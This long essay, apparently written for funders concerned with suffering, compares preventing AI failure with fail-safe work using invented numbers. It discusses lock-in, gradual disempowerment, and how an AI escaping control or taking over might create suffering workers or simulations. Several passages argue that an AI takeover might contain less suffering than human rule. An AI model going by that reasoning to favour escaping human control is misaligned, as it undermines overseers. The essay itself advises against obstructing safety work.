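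People could also lose their influence slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil states live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. Elections would continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Firms and governments that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose out to those that didn't.

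People might lose the option to reduce the suffering of animals and digital minds before they lose the option to reduce their own. Chickens, for example, can't gain protection by withholding cooperation from the state, so only the deliberate choices of voters, shoppers and donors protect them. If those choices stopped having much effect, people might live comfortably and still be unable to end a cruel industry. A commenter on *Here Are The Pathways* imagines such a world, where life is good for humans while other beings suffer permanently for a minor convenience.

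Gradual loss of influence belongs in p if AI systems end up holding power for good, even if parliaments still meet. If a few hundred owners and officials end up with the power instead, everybody else's loss of influence lowers a. This route is slower than a coup, so people have more time to notice and reverse it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, people get even more time. But Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

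Space settlement could close the option even if nobody seizes or loses power. One example of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* is a world where independent groups send settlers in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy at the speed of light. If people on Earth then discovered that a common kind of digital worker was in constant pain, the settlers would hear about it far too late, and nobody could make them respond. If only part of the suffering is out of reach, it is simpler to lower r for that part and leave a unchanged.

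This might happen soon after AI starts to speed up industry. MacAskill says that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If settlers could claim whatever they reached first, each group would have a reason to leave before any agreement was reached. But they would lose very little by waiting a century, so people who could trust one another to wait would have good reason to do so.

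In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, one sceptic doubts that space favours permanent dominance by one actor, because of radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data over such distances. This makes a space empire less likely, but without a dominant actor, nobody could hold the others back. Another participant guesses that fast growth on Earth could give one actor a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. That actor could make everyone wait, so the order of the closing events also affects a.

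### The record of regimes that did not last

History seems to count against permanent lock-in. Regimes that were meant to last forever have nearly always ended, and even constitutions tend to be short-lived. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. The mean lifespan was 17 years. Half were likely to end by age 18, and only 19% to survive to 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, put the median at 19 years. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found a mean of 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Sweden's constitution lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

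If future regimes were like this, a lock-in would usually close the option for only a few decades, and the suffering in the meantime would lower r. But the record may overstate how much changes. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of each new constitution with the one it replaced, and the two still correlated at 0.53, where 1 would mean they matched perfectly. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844 and, on their reading, had been authoritarian throughout. Some defeats are also permanent. MacAskill's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209, about 200,000 of them died, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

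Elkins and colleagues' explanation of why constitutions end is more useful here than the lifespans. They think most end after a leader wants more power than the rules allow, often during a war or another crisis. A leader who expects others to enforce the rules obeys them or gets them amended, and otherwise he replaces them. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937, and very few people were ready to defend it. In Mexico, by contrast, a one-term limit for presidents has held since 1917. By this reasoning, a constitution enforced by loyal AI soldiers should last far longer than any in the data, because nobody could expect to break it and get away with it.

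Finnveden and colleagues examine why states have been unstable and ask which causes would remain:

| Past cause of change | Whether it would still limit rulers who have obedient AI |
|---|---|
| Foreign invasion or pressure | Yes, unless one power dominates or defence is much easier than attack |
| Ageing and death | No, if rulers live indefinitely or AI preserves their aims |
| New technology | Less and less, as people run out of major inventions |
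| Coups and rebellion | Hardly at all, once loyal AI does the work of soldiers and officials |

The evidence is mixed on how much leaders' deaths contribute to political change. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because many lose power in other ways first.

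The effect of ending death therefore depends on whether rebellion has ended too. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance each year of being overthrown and a 3% chance of dying. He can expect to rule for about 1/0.13 ≈ 8 years. Without death he could expect to rule for 10 years, and without rebellion for 33. If he faced neither, nothing in the calculation would end his rule. So past regimes give a fair idea of *a* in the years before AI can replace soldiers and officials, and in a world of rivals strong enough to invade one another. They are very poor evidence about a single power with loyal AI forces.

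A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether immortal rulers with conflicting values might fight one another forever, so that natural selection would keep the future open. This could be right if some values make their holders stronger. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be equally good at pursuing any goal, in which case no values would have an advantage. Even if endless war kept the future changing, there may be nobody who can stop suffering.

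### When lock-in reduces suffering

People can also lock in protection. If a government permanently banned the creation of minds in extreme pain and had AI enforce the ban, it would have used the option as successfully as anyone could. A funder should count this as a success in *w* and *r*, because counting it as a closed option would penalise the best possible result. Some fixed rules, such as a guarantee that elections and open debate will continue, can even keep *a* high. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

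Some bad lock-ins also prevent something worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the great powers are considering a treaty that would leave 5 units of suffering in place forever. Without it, there is a 30% chance that a cruel regime conquers the others and causes 20 units. Otherwise, people eventually get suffering down to 1 unit. Refusing the treaty leads to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 units on average, so the treaty is better, even though it removes any option to reduce suffering later. If the chance of conquest were 10%, refusing would lead to 2.9 units on average, and the treaty would be a mistake. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 21%.

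A funder who only noticed that the treaty reduces *a* to zero would reject it in both cases. They should also lower *D* or *g* to account for the cruelty the treaty prevents. By contrast, a society that fixes its present moral code simply because it is sure the code is right closes the option and protects nobody.

### Setting a from events, dates and the time people need

Finnveden and colleagues observe that if there is some fixed chance every year that society settles into a permanent state, it will almost certainly do so eventually. The funder therefore can't assign a value to *a* without specifying a date by which people would act. Estimating *a* also requires a list of events that could close off the choice, a guess at when they could begin, the chance of each, and the number of years people would need to act.

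The period in question probably starts when AGI arrives, or with the fast technological growth that might follow. In 2025, MacAskill put the chance that such growth would begin within ten years at over one in three, and cited forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. The past is a rough guide to how many years people need to act against suffering. Britain banned the slave trade 26 years before it passed a law against slavery in most of its colonies, and people have let factory farming grow for about a century. AI may help people understand minds sooner, but it may also speed up arms races and power struggles far more than it speeds up lawmaking.

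This table illustrates the estimate for severe futures that come from an honest mistake. It gives the chance of each event in the first ten years after AGI and in the next twenty. All the numbers are invented.

| Event that closes the option | Years 1–10 | Years 11–30 |
|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes power | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| AI-enforced rules or designed successors fix who counts morally | 0.08 | 0.06 |
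| Most people lose their influence to a few owners and officials | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Settlers leave the solar system before any agreement | 0.01 | 0.06 |

If the events are independent, the option stays open for the first ten years with probability 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.83, and for the next twenty with probability 0.81. If people need thirty years to discover the mistake and act on it, a is the product, about 0.68. If they need sixty and the later risks continue at the same rate, a is about 0.50. The events are probably not independent, because people who seize power are likely to lock in the rules as well. If all four events always happened together, a would be about 0.86 for thirty years.

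The other kinds of future need their own estimates. Suppose that in mild futures the risks are half as large and people need twenty years. Suppose also that futures trapped by competition have the same risks as honest mistakes, but that people need sixty years to agree on a way out. Where the rulers are indifferent or cruel, others would have to replace or outlast them, so a is only 0.2. The table combines these values with the last section's central estimates of w and g, and keeps r at 0.9.

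| Kind of future | a | u |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Severe, honest mistake | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Severe, trapped by competition | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Severe, indifferent or cruel rulers | 0.20 | −0.20 |

After weighting by suffering, u is about 0.09, compared with 0.14 when a was 0.9 everywhere. The gain from the prevention programme falls from 0.059 to 0.056 units. Even if the option never closed, the gain would be 0.060, well below the 0.080 from fail-safe work. Lock-in makes little difference to this comparison because w is already so low where most of the suffering is.

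The value of a matters most for honest mistakes, where people would act if they could. Raising a to 1 in those futures would remove 0.17 more units under human control, nearly as much as raising it to 1 in all the other futures combined. Halving every chance in the table of events would raise a from 0.68 to 0.82, and halving the time people need, from thirty years to fifteen, would raise it to 0.79. A funder who can't say much about the odds of a coup may still be able to judge how long people would need to find out which digital minds suffer.

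## Estimating what an AI failure takes away

The running example still uses placeholders for r, the share of suffering that people could remove if they used the option (0.9 so far), and L, the expected suffering after an AI failure (usually 10). A funder has to consider them together, because the option adds value only if people in control would do more to reduce suffering than would happen anyway after a failure.

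Something could still reduce suffering after humans lose the power to decide how the world goes. AI systems might have some concern for others, or keep to a bargain, or fall back on a safeguard that people installed earlier. Let M be the suffering a failure would cause if nothing softened it, and let v be the share of M that such things remove, so that L = M(1 − v). A prevention programme then gains

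x(L − D(1 − u)) = x(M − D) + x(Du − Mv).

The option is now worth Du − Mv instead of Du. If people remove 90% of the suffering in mild futures and none in severe ones, Du is 0.72 units. With M = 10, a v of just over 7% reduces the option's value to zero.

### What people in control could remove

People who control very capable AI could probably end most kinds of suffering if they tried. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome if it became a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. This would help most in futures where competition perpetuates suffering, for instance if anxious copies of human minds were more productive workers than happy ones. The same authority could also cause lock-in, so it can lower a as well as raise r.

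Designers might also be able to avoid the problem. Sotala and Gloor mention David Pearce's idea of minds that are motivated by "gradients of bliss" and would never need to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that even if the most efficient workers were not the happiest, designers could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity.

Having the technology is not the same as using it. Sotala and Gloor point out that about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste. That is a reason for a low w. The estimate of r should include only what would stop people who were really trying:

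- Some suffering happens before they act. If it continued at a steady rate for a thousand years and people acted after thirty, they would miss 3% of it.
- Some is out of reach, for instance among settlers who left long ago. Suppose this is a tenth.
- Some they don't know how to end. Suppose this is a tenth of the rest.

These invented figures give r = 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.79. Using 0.79 instead of 0.9 in every kind of future lowers u from the last section from about 0.09 to 0.07, and reduces the gain from the prevention programme from 0.056 to 0.055 units. Changing L by one unit changes that gain by 0.01, so a funder with limited time should spend much more of it estimating L than r.

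### Suffering that already exists elsewhere

Some of the suffering that people could remove may have nothing to do with humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate that humanity might relieve twice as much suffering as it creates depended on the universe already containing beings that matter. They suggest, for example, that basic physical processes might have some form of experience, or that our world might be a simulation whose inhabitants can affect what lies outside it. They call these ideas highly speculative and think most of the value comes from discoveries nobody can name yet. Their best evidence is that people have often found new things to care about. Concern for wild animals, for example, is fairly recent.

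Such suffering exists whoever rules the Earth, so a funder should add it to both D and M. It affects the value of prevention only if humans and AI systems would end different amounts of it. An indifferent AI might end some by accident. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, describes the popular story in which a rogue AI mines other planets for materials, ending any suffering there. If people in control would relieve 1 unit and the AI would end 0.6 units, this part of the option is worth only 0.4 units.

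People might also make things worse. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Tomasik thinks even if future people came to care about experience in basic physics, they would be more likely to make physics livelier than to calm it down. Someone who wanted less of that experience would count the result as harm.

### Three ways an AI outcome can go wrong

Gloor sorts bad outcomes by how far the builders of the first superintelligence succeeded in giving it the goals they wanted. The table also shows where each outcome belongs in the formula.

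| Type of outcome | What goes wrong | Where its suffering belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI gone bad | The AI has exactly the goals its builders intended, and the goals are bad | D |
| Near miss | Careful builders almost give it good goals | L |
| Uncontrolled AI | The AI has goals that nobody intended | L |

**Controlled AI gone bad.** Builders might not care about animals or digital minds, or might want to punish their enemies. They might also pursue something good too single-mindedly. Gloor's example is an AI that maximises happiness and gives no weight to other people's values. All else equal, it would avoid causing suffering. But Sotala and Gloor cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally might use workers that suffer, because designing ones that don't would take time.

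Preventing loss of control does not prevent these outcomes, because they happen while humans are in control. It can even make them more common, since each failure it prevents leaves humans in control, and in some of those futures the people in control have bad goals. If builders permanently hand power to an AI that they can no longer correct, humans have lost control by the definition used here, even though the builders chose to do it. But safety work that only makes AI systems do what their builders want would not stop them, so a funder should leave this borderline case out of x.

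**Near misses.** An AI might try to fill the universe with happy people but be slightly wrong about what makes people happy. Tomasik imagines simulated humans that go mad because the AI saved computing power by leaving out details. An AI that learns its values from human history might also learn the wrong ones. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams.

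Tomasik thinks the danger of this kind of outcome may be greatest when people know enough to give an AI roughly human values but not enough to keep control of it. An AI with random goals is very unlikely to create distorted humans, and people who keep control can notice mistakes and fix them. Some prevention work could therefore make failures less common but make those that still happen worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten AI failures would bring 3 units of suffering and the tenth would be a near miss that brings 73, for an average L of 10. If 4.08 units would remain under human control, a prevention programme that cut the probability of failure by one percentage point, reducing both kinds in proportion, would lower expected suffering by 0.059 units. Now suppose that the programme cuts ordinary failures by 1.2 points but turns some of them into near misses, which rise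 by 0.2 points. The total probability of failure still falls by one point, but expected suffering changes by −0.012 × 3 + 0.002 × 73 + 0.01 × 4.08, an increase of about 0.15 units. A funder should therefore ask which failures a programme prevents, as well as how many.

### How an indifferent AI could cause suffering

Gloor does not expect an uncontrolled AI to have goals that concern minds at all, unless its design copies the brain. Any suffering would come from what it did to achieve its goals.

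An AI that escaped human control would need workers, scientists and engineers of some kind. Pain evolved in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be one of the simplest ways to steer an agent away from trouble, and an AI might build it into its workers for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor add that these workers might feel little pleasure. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones help individuals build skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might have use only for the responses that negative emotions prompt.

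An AI might also simulate people to understand human psychology, or replay the evolution of life many times to estimate how likely it was to meet aliens. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain minds, they would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

Finally, the AI might come into conflict with AI systems from other civilisations. They could fight where their territories meet, or one could create suffering minds to extort another that cares about them.

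In a human society, some people would object to all this. Human empathy came from conditions such as parenting, and a superintelligence that ruled alone would have no such reason to care. Sotala and Gloor therefore think its workers could suffer vastly more than the members of an advanced human civilisation.

There are also reasons to expect less suffering. Tomasik points out that a factory may need very few adaptable minds to run it once it is built, and that simulating a planet in full detail might take a planet-sized computer. Neither limit is firm. For example, an AI could simulate animals in detail and rocks only roughly.

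The AI's goals matter too. Gloor compares an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip. The first makes fewer paperclips whenever it uses resources for anything else, while the second can use almost all its resources for research and defence. The second might therefore cause more suffering, despite its more modest goal.

Nobody knows which processes can suffer, and this uncertainty could matter more than anything above. M could be close to zero if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness that workers don't need, or enormous if simple programs can suffer.

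### Whether AI rule would contain more suffering than human rule

After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill concludes that calling a takeover bad for the long-term future means judging that civilisation worse than a human-controlled one. He suspects that most readers would judge it worse. But he sees no strong reason to be confident in that judgement while refusing to judge whether a US-dominated world would be better or worse than a China-dominated one.

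Human rule has an obvious advantage for people who count happiness as well as suffering, because humans are more likely to create the things that humans value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that nearly all moral views would prefer settlement inspired by human values to settlement by an AI with arbitrary ones. Someone who counts only suffering can't rely on this, because an AI might create less suffering than humans would. In their algebra for civilisations of animals or extraterrestrials, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that such a civilisation would have a worse ratio of good to bad than a human one, but also less of both, because most of what it did would be neutral by human standards.

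Let k be the ratio of good to bad in the human civilisation, q the fraction of that ratio that the other civilisation achieves, and s its total amount of good and bad compared with the human total. The suffering in the other civilisation, divided by the suffering in the human one, is then

s(k + 1) / (qk + 1).

If k is 4 and q is a quarter, the AI civilisation has as much bad as good. But if s is 0.3, it contains only 0.3 × 5 / 2 = 0.75 times as much suffering as the human civilisation. If s is 0.5, it contains 1.25 times as much. The amounts are equal at s = 0.4. An AI civilisation can be much worse overall than a human one and still contain less suffering, as long as it mostly does things that don't involve minds.

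Tomasik has tried the comparison item by item, using numbers he describes as made up. In the table, larger numbers mean more suffering.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and internal programs that can suffer | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would find crazy | 10 | |
| Nature that people preserve or simulate | | 3.2 |
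| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | 15 |
| Finding ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228 |

These totals put a rogue AI slightly ahead. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars". Halving the 100 for simulations, which covers things like violent video games with conscious monsters, would bring the human total down to 178. Leaving out the row about enlarging the universe gives 110 for the rogue AI and 158 for the human-inspired one.

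The −50 resembles the option to reduce suffering later, since it represents what people might learn to do about it. It removes 18% of the 278 units in the other rows. But Tomasik also lowered the human figure for experiments to allow for empathy, so 18% leaves out some of what people would do. The total to compare with L is 228, which already includes both reductions.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a takeover by AI systems with a takeover by a person or small group using AI. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can watch them closely during training, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness. A person who would seize the world is also likely to be worse than average, and might be sadistic or vengeful.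 An AI with strange goals would have no reason to hurt people just for the sake of hurting them.

Davidson also gives arguments on the other side. If an AI seizes power, its training has failed, so the kindness of ordinary models may be a poor guide to how kind it would be. People know roughly how much human values vary, but future AI systems could have almost any values, so the ones that take over could be very bad. Developers may also train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and much less on kindness.

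In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted, and that humans may struggle even to understand those goals. Another says people living under a tyrant still have some chance of changing the world back, while extinction ends that chance forever. The value of that chance for reducing suffering later depends on how firmly the tyrant has locked in his rule. A third commenter thinks extinction by AI could be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering.

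For suffering alone, Davidson's argument is strongest on g and weaker on by-products, which an AI can cause without meaning harm. It concerns human takeovers, which are only some of the futures under human control, so it matters most if a prevention programme tends to replace AI takeovers with human ones. In the last section's estimates, severe futures with indifferent or cruel rulers had D = 20 and u = −0.20, so 24 units of suffering remained. A programme that moved one percentage point of probability from AI failure, at L = 10, to such futures would increase suffering by 0.14 units.

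### What could still reduce suffering after a failure

**AI systems with some concern for others.** Davidson points out that training an AI to accept correction and training it to have good values are different tasks. If an AI takes over, the first has clearly failed, but the second may have partly succeeded. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion adds that a funder should compare worlds where safety work barely failed with worlds where it barely succeeded, since those are the worlds extra work can change. When safety work barely fails, the AI is more likely to keep some human values, which raises v. But closeness to human values also makes near misses more likely, which raises M.

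Gloor thinks an AI devoted to creating happiness could avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause, perhaps by giving up no more than 15% of that happiness. It might do this as part of a compromise with others who care about suffering. He suggests that AI systems with modest goals may be easier to compromise with, which would partly offset the extra suffering they might otherwise cause. But once humans have lost power they have little to offer, so any agreement would probably have to rest on earlier promises or on other AI systems strong enough to enforce it. The more suffering such agreements prevent, the less the option to reduce suffering later is worth.

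**Partial human influence.** People might survive an AI failure with a region of their own. If they kept a tenth of the world and treated it as they would have treated the whole, the failure would take away nine tenths of the option's value. One commenter imagines an AI government with a fixed term, after which people could replace it or end the arrangement. If they really could end it, this would not be an AI failure.

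Gloor's backup goal is one example of a safeguard installed before a failure. He also suggests that researchers who don't expect a sudden leap in ability could test early systems on goals that would do little harm if the leap happened anyway. Tomasik would much rather lose control of an AI whose goal was to minimise something than one whose goal was to maximise something. Sotala and Gloor describe Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values, because a small error could reverse it and make the AI pursue everything people hate. Sotala and Gloor also warn against making the reduction of suffering the backup goal, because rival AI systems could then threaten to create suffering to get their way.

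All four reduce the gain from both prevention and further fail-safe work. If v is 0.2 and M is 10, L falls to 8. The fail-safe programme then gains 0.2 × 0.04 × 8 = 0.064 units instead of 0.080, a drop of a fifth. If 4.08 units remain under human control, the prevention programme gains 0.039 instead of 0.059, a drop of about a third. Prevention loses a larger share because some suffering remains under human control, so the difference between the two worlds shrinks by a larger proportion than L does.

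### When an AI failure would bring less suffering than human control

Tomasik's totals imply that L is about 92% of the suffering left under human control. If 4.08 units are left, L is about 3.8, far below the 10 used so far. The table shows the gain from a programme that lowers the probability of failure by one percentage point, assuming L is 3. All the numbers are invented, and a negative gain means more suffering.

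| What people do with the option | Suffering left under human control | Gain from prevention |
|---|---|---|
| They have no option | 4.80 | −0.018 |
| They remove 72% in every future | 1.34 | +0.017 |
| They remove 90% in mild futures and none in severe ones | 4.08 | −0.011 |

As in the earlier case of L = 4, prevention increases suffering without the option and seems to reduce it when u averages 0.72. But if people act only in mild futures, prevention increases suffering even though the average u is still 0.72. The covariance between u and D changed which programme was better at L = 10, and here it changes whether prevention helps at all.

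With the last section's estimates, which put u at about 0.09, the gain is −0.014. If the figure for mild futures stays at 0.9, the gain is positive only if people remove more than 27% of the suffering in severe futures. The fail-safe programme gains 0.2 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.024 units in every row, which is more than even the favourable average.

The result also depends on being fairly sure that L is low. If there is a 16% chance that L is 10 and it is otherwise 3, its average is about 4.1, just enough for prevention to reduce suffering in the table's last row. So little is known about which processes can suffer that it would be hard to justify putting the chance of an L that high below 16%. The possibility of near misses might be enough on its own to justify a 16% chance.

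The negative numbers measure only suffering. An AI failure might kill everyone, and it would permanently take away people's power to shape their own future. It could also prevent most of the happiness and achievement that humanity might otherwise have had. Someone who cares about any of these things has strong reasons to prevent an AI failure even if L is 3, and most people who care about suffering care about these things too.

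Even someone who cared only about suffering would have no good reason to make an AI failure more likely or obstruct safety work, because the estimates are far too rough and doing so would set them against almost everyone else. Sotala and Gloor recommend that when value systems disagree about such a trade-off, people look for work that lowers one risk without raising the other. Gloor thinks nearly all value systems would welcome fail-safe measures, or at least not object to them. By these estimates, a funder who believes that L is 3 would do better to spend the next grant on those measures, or on making people more likely to act in severe futures.

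## Combining the estimates and choosing what to fund

With an estimate for every factor, a funder can compare the two kinds of work in five steps:

1. Estimate p, the probability of an AI failure, and L, the suffering a failure would bring.
2. Split human-controlled futures by severity and estimate D, the suffering if nobody later acts, for each kind.
3. Estimate a, w, r and g for each kind and calculate u = a × w × r − g.
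4. Work out how much suffering people would leave under human control. Subtract it from L and multiply by x, the amount by which a prevention grant lowers p.
5. Compare the result with p × f × L, the gain from spending the same money on fail-safe work that cuts L by a fraction f.

The estimate of D must leave out any later reforms, or the funder will count the option twice. The funder should also multiply u by D for each kind of future before adding the results together, because u is probably lowest where D is highest.

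### The example worked through

Take p = 0.2 and L = 10, with g = 0 everywhere. These values, and those in the table, are invented.

| Kind of future | Probability | D | a | w | r | u | Suffering removed × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.072 |

People remove about 0.42 of the 4.8 units and leave 4.38. A grant that lowers p by one percentage point therefore gains 0.01 × (10 − 4.38) ≈ 0.056 units. Spending the same money to cut L by 4% gains 0.2 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.080 units, so the funder should choose fail-safe work.

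Prevention would have gained 0.052 even if nobody ever used the option, so the option adds only 0.004, and that figure assumes no deliberate harm. The earlier central estimate of g in severe futures was 0.11, which would add 0.44 units and cancel everything that people remove.

### What would change the answer

Prevention ties with fail-safe work if people remove 2.8 units of suffering instead of 0.42. Even if they removed 90% of the suffering in mild futures, or 0.72 units, they would still have to remove 2.08 of the 4 units in severe futures. That would require a u of about 0.52 for severe futures, compared with 0.018 in the table above.

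A funder with no idea what u is can start with f. With L = 10 and no deliberate harm, prevention is better whenever the fail-safe grant would cut L by less than 2.6%, even if nobody ever uses the option. Fail-safe work is better whenever it would cut L by more than 5%, even if people would one day end all the suffering under their control. The option affects the choice only when the cut is between those two figures, as the 4% in the example is.

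The choice also depends on p, though less than it seems to. If p were below about 0.14 and a grant could still lower it by a full percentage point, prevention would be the better choice, because fail-safe work helps only if a failure happens. But a reduction that large is harder to achieve when the risk is small. If a grant instead removes a fixed fraction of the risk, such as a twentieth, both gains are proportional to p, so p doesn't affect which is larger.

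The next table changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Left under human control | Gain from prevention | Gain from fail-safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.38 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| L = 3 | 4.38 | −0.014 | 0.024 |
| L = 30 | 4.38 | 0.256 | 0.240 |
| u = 0.3 in severe futures | 3.25 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| u = 0.7 in severe futures | 1.65 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| g = 0.2 in severe futures | 5.18 | 0.048 | 0.080 |
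| g = 1 in severe futures | 8.38 | 0.016 | 0.080 |
| L = 30, and g = 1 in severe futures | 8.38 | 0.216 | 0.240 |

L has by far the largest effect, and prevention overtakes fail-safe work at an L of about 22. But L alone doesn't settle the choice, because a g of 1 puts fail-safe work back ahead at L = 30, as the last row shows. In the earlier example about threats, 1% of a severe future's resources was enough to produce a g of 1, so that value is less extreme than it sounds.

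### Which work can wait

Nobody can install a backup goal in an AI system that has already taken over. Fail-safe measures help only if they are in place before the failure, so the option to reduce suffering later can't replace them.

Not everything has to be built today, though. Suppose a tenth of the risk of failure falls in the next five years. A funder who saves the money for five years gives up a tenth of the benefit, but does better overall if research by then allows the same money to achieve over 11% more. That could easily be true in a field that is still working out what to build. But the people who train the system that causes the failure may not know at the time that it will.

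Some work reduces suffering in the futures where humans keep control, such as finding out which digital minds suffer or drafting laws to protect them. People could do this work later, when they would know more, but they will do it only if the choice is still open and they want to. The probability of that is a × w, which in the example is 0.48 in mild futures and 0.02 in severe ones. Leaving the work to them is therefore better if, with the same resources, they would achieve more than about twice as much as people could today in mild futures, and more than fifty times as much in severe ones.

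After a century of research on consciousness, later people could plausibly do twice as well as people today, so a funder can reasonably leave much of the work on mild futures to them. The fiftyfold improvement needed in severe futures is much less plausible. If a and w were both 0.9 in those futures, later people would need to do only about a quarter better, and waiting would make sense there too. The option therefore matters more to a funder deciding whether to postpone this kind of work than to one deciding whether to pay for fail-safe measures.

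### Keeping choices open on purpose

A funder can also pay to raise a and w directly. In the example, raising a from 0.2 to 0.3 in severe futures gains 0.029 units, after allowing for the 0.2 chance that humans lose control. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 0.058. Doing both gains 0.115, more than the two added together, because the choice does little good unless it is still open and people would use it.

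These are large changes for one grant to make. Preventing severe futures is worth much more. Within the futures humans control, moving one percentage point of probability from severe to mild gains about 0.153 units, nearly three times what prevention gains from a one-point change in p. Measures that people describe as keeping options open may therefore do most of their good by lowering D.

*How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by MacAskill, lists four such measures. He warns that he hasn't examined the essay's ideas deeply and expects many to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

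MacAskill wants to stop democracies from becoming autocratic, make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves, and keep any autocracy from dominating the world after AGI. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and could limit even senior executives' access to the models. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch oversee it.

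This looks like the best of the four for a funder worried about severe futures, because many of those futures involve rulers nobody can remove. But some of the proposals work against prevention. Speeding up AI development in democracies could feed an arms race, as Forethought admits, and racing developers have less time for safety. Democracy also doesn't guarantee a high w, since factory farming became enormous in countries with free elections.

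**Governing space.** Countries could agree not to claim resources beyond Earth until they have settled how to share them. The agreement could take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Forethought also suggests that any new space law include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Few people would bother to oppose such a clause today.

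Few would oppose delaying settlement because it seems far off, but that is also the main obstacle to a delay. The officials who could negotiate such rules seem to think rapid settlement is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years, so they don't discuss it seriously. MacAskill expects that the world probably won't delay settlement, and that whoever takes resources first may keep them. A delay also does nothing about suffering unless people use the time well. MacAskill lists but doesn't answer the most important question here, whether owners of distant resources would be allowed to create beings that suffer terribly.

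**Making commitments temporary.** A new law or institution could expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew it. Forethought points out that expiry could instead depend on the amount of computation performed, in case AI makes events move much faster. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years.

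Elkins and colleagues found that national constitutions have a median lifespan of 19 years, so for much of history an expiry date of that length would have made little difference. It would matter far more for rules that AI systems enforce. But good rules would expire too. Suppose a ban on creating minds in agony must be renewed every 20 years, with an invented 80% chance of passing each time. The chance that it survives five renewals, or a century, is about a third. A funder who cares about suffering might want expiry dates on rules about ownership but not on rules against extreme cruelty.

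**Slowing the intelligence explosion.** An intelligence explosion is a possible surge in AI progress once AI systems do most of the research that improves them. Slowing it would give people more time before several closing events. Forethought gives two reasons for pessimism. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other could race ahead, and software progress is hard to police. But political leaders have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and might remove them from power. They would also probably find out if a rival cheated, and could respond by speeding up too.

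Any plan that relies on one country or project having a large lead could also give a small group enormous power. Slowing AI progress raises *a* only if it delays the closing events more than it delays people's understanding of suffering. If people need AI systems to find out which minds suffer, slower progress also postpones that discovery.

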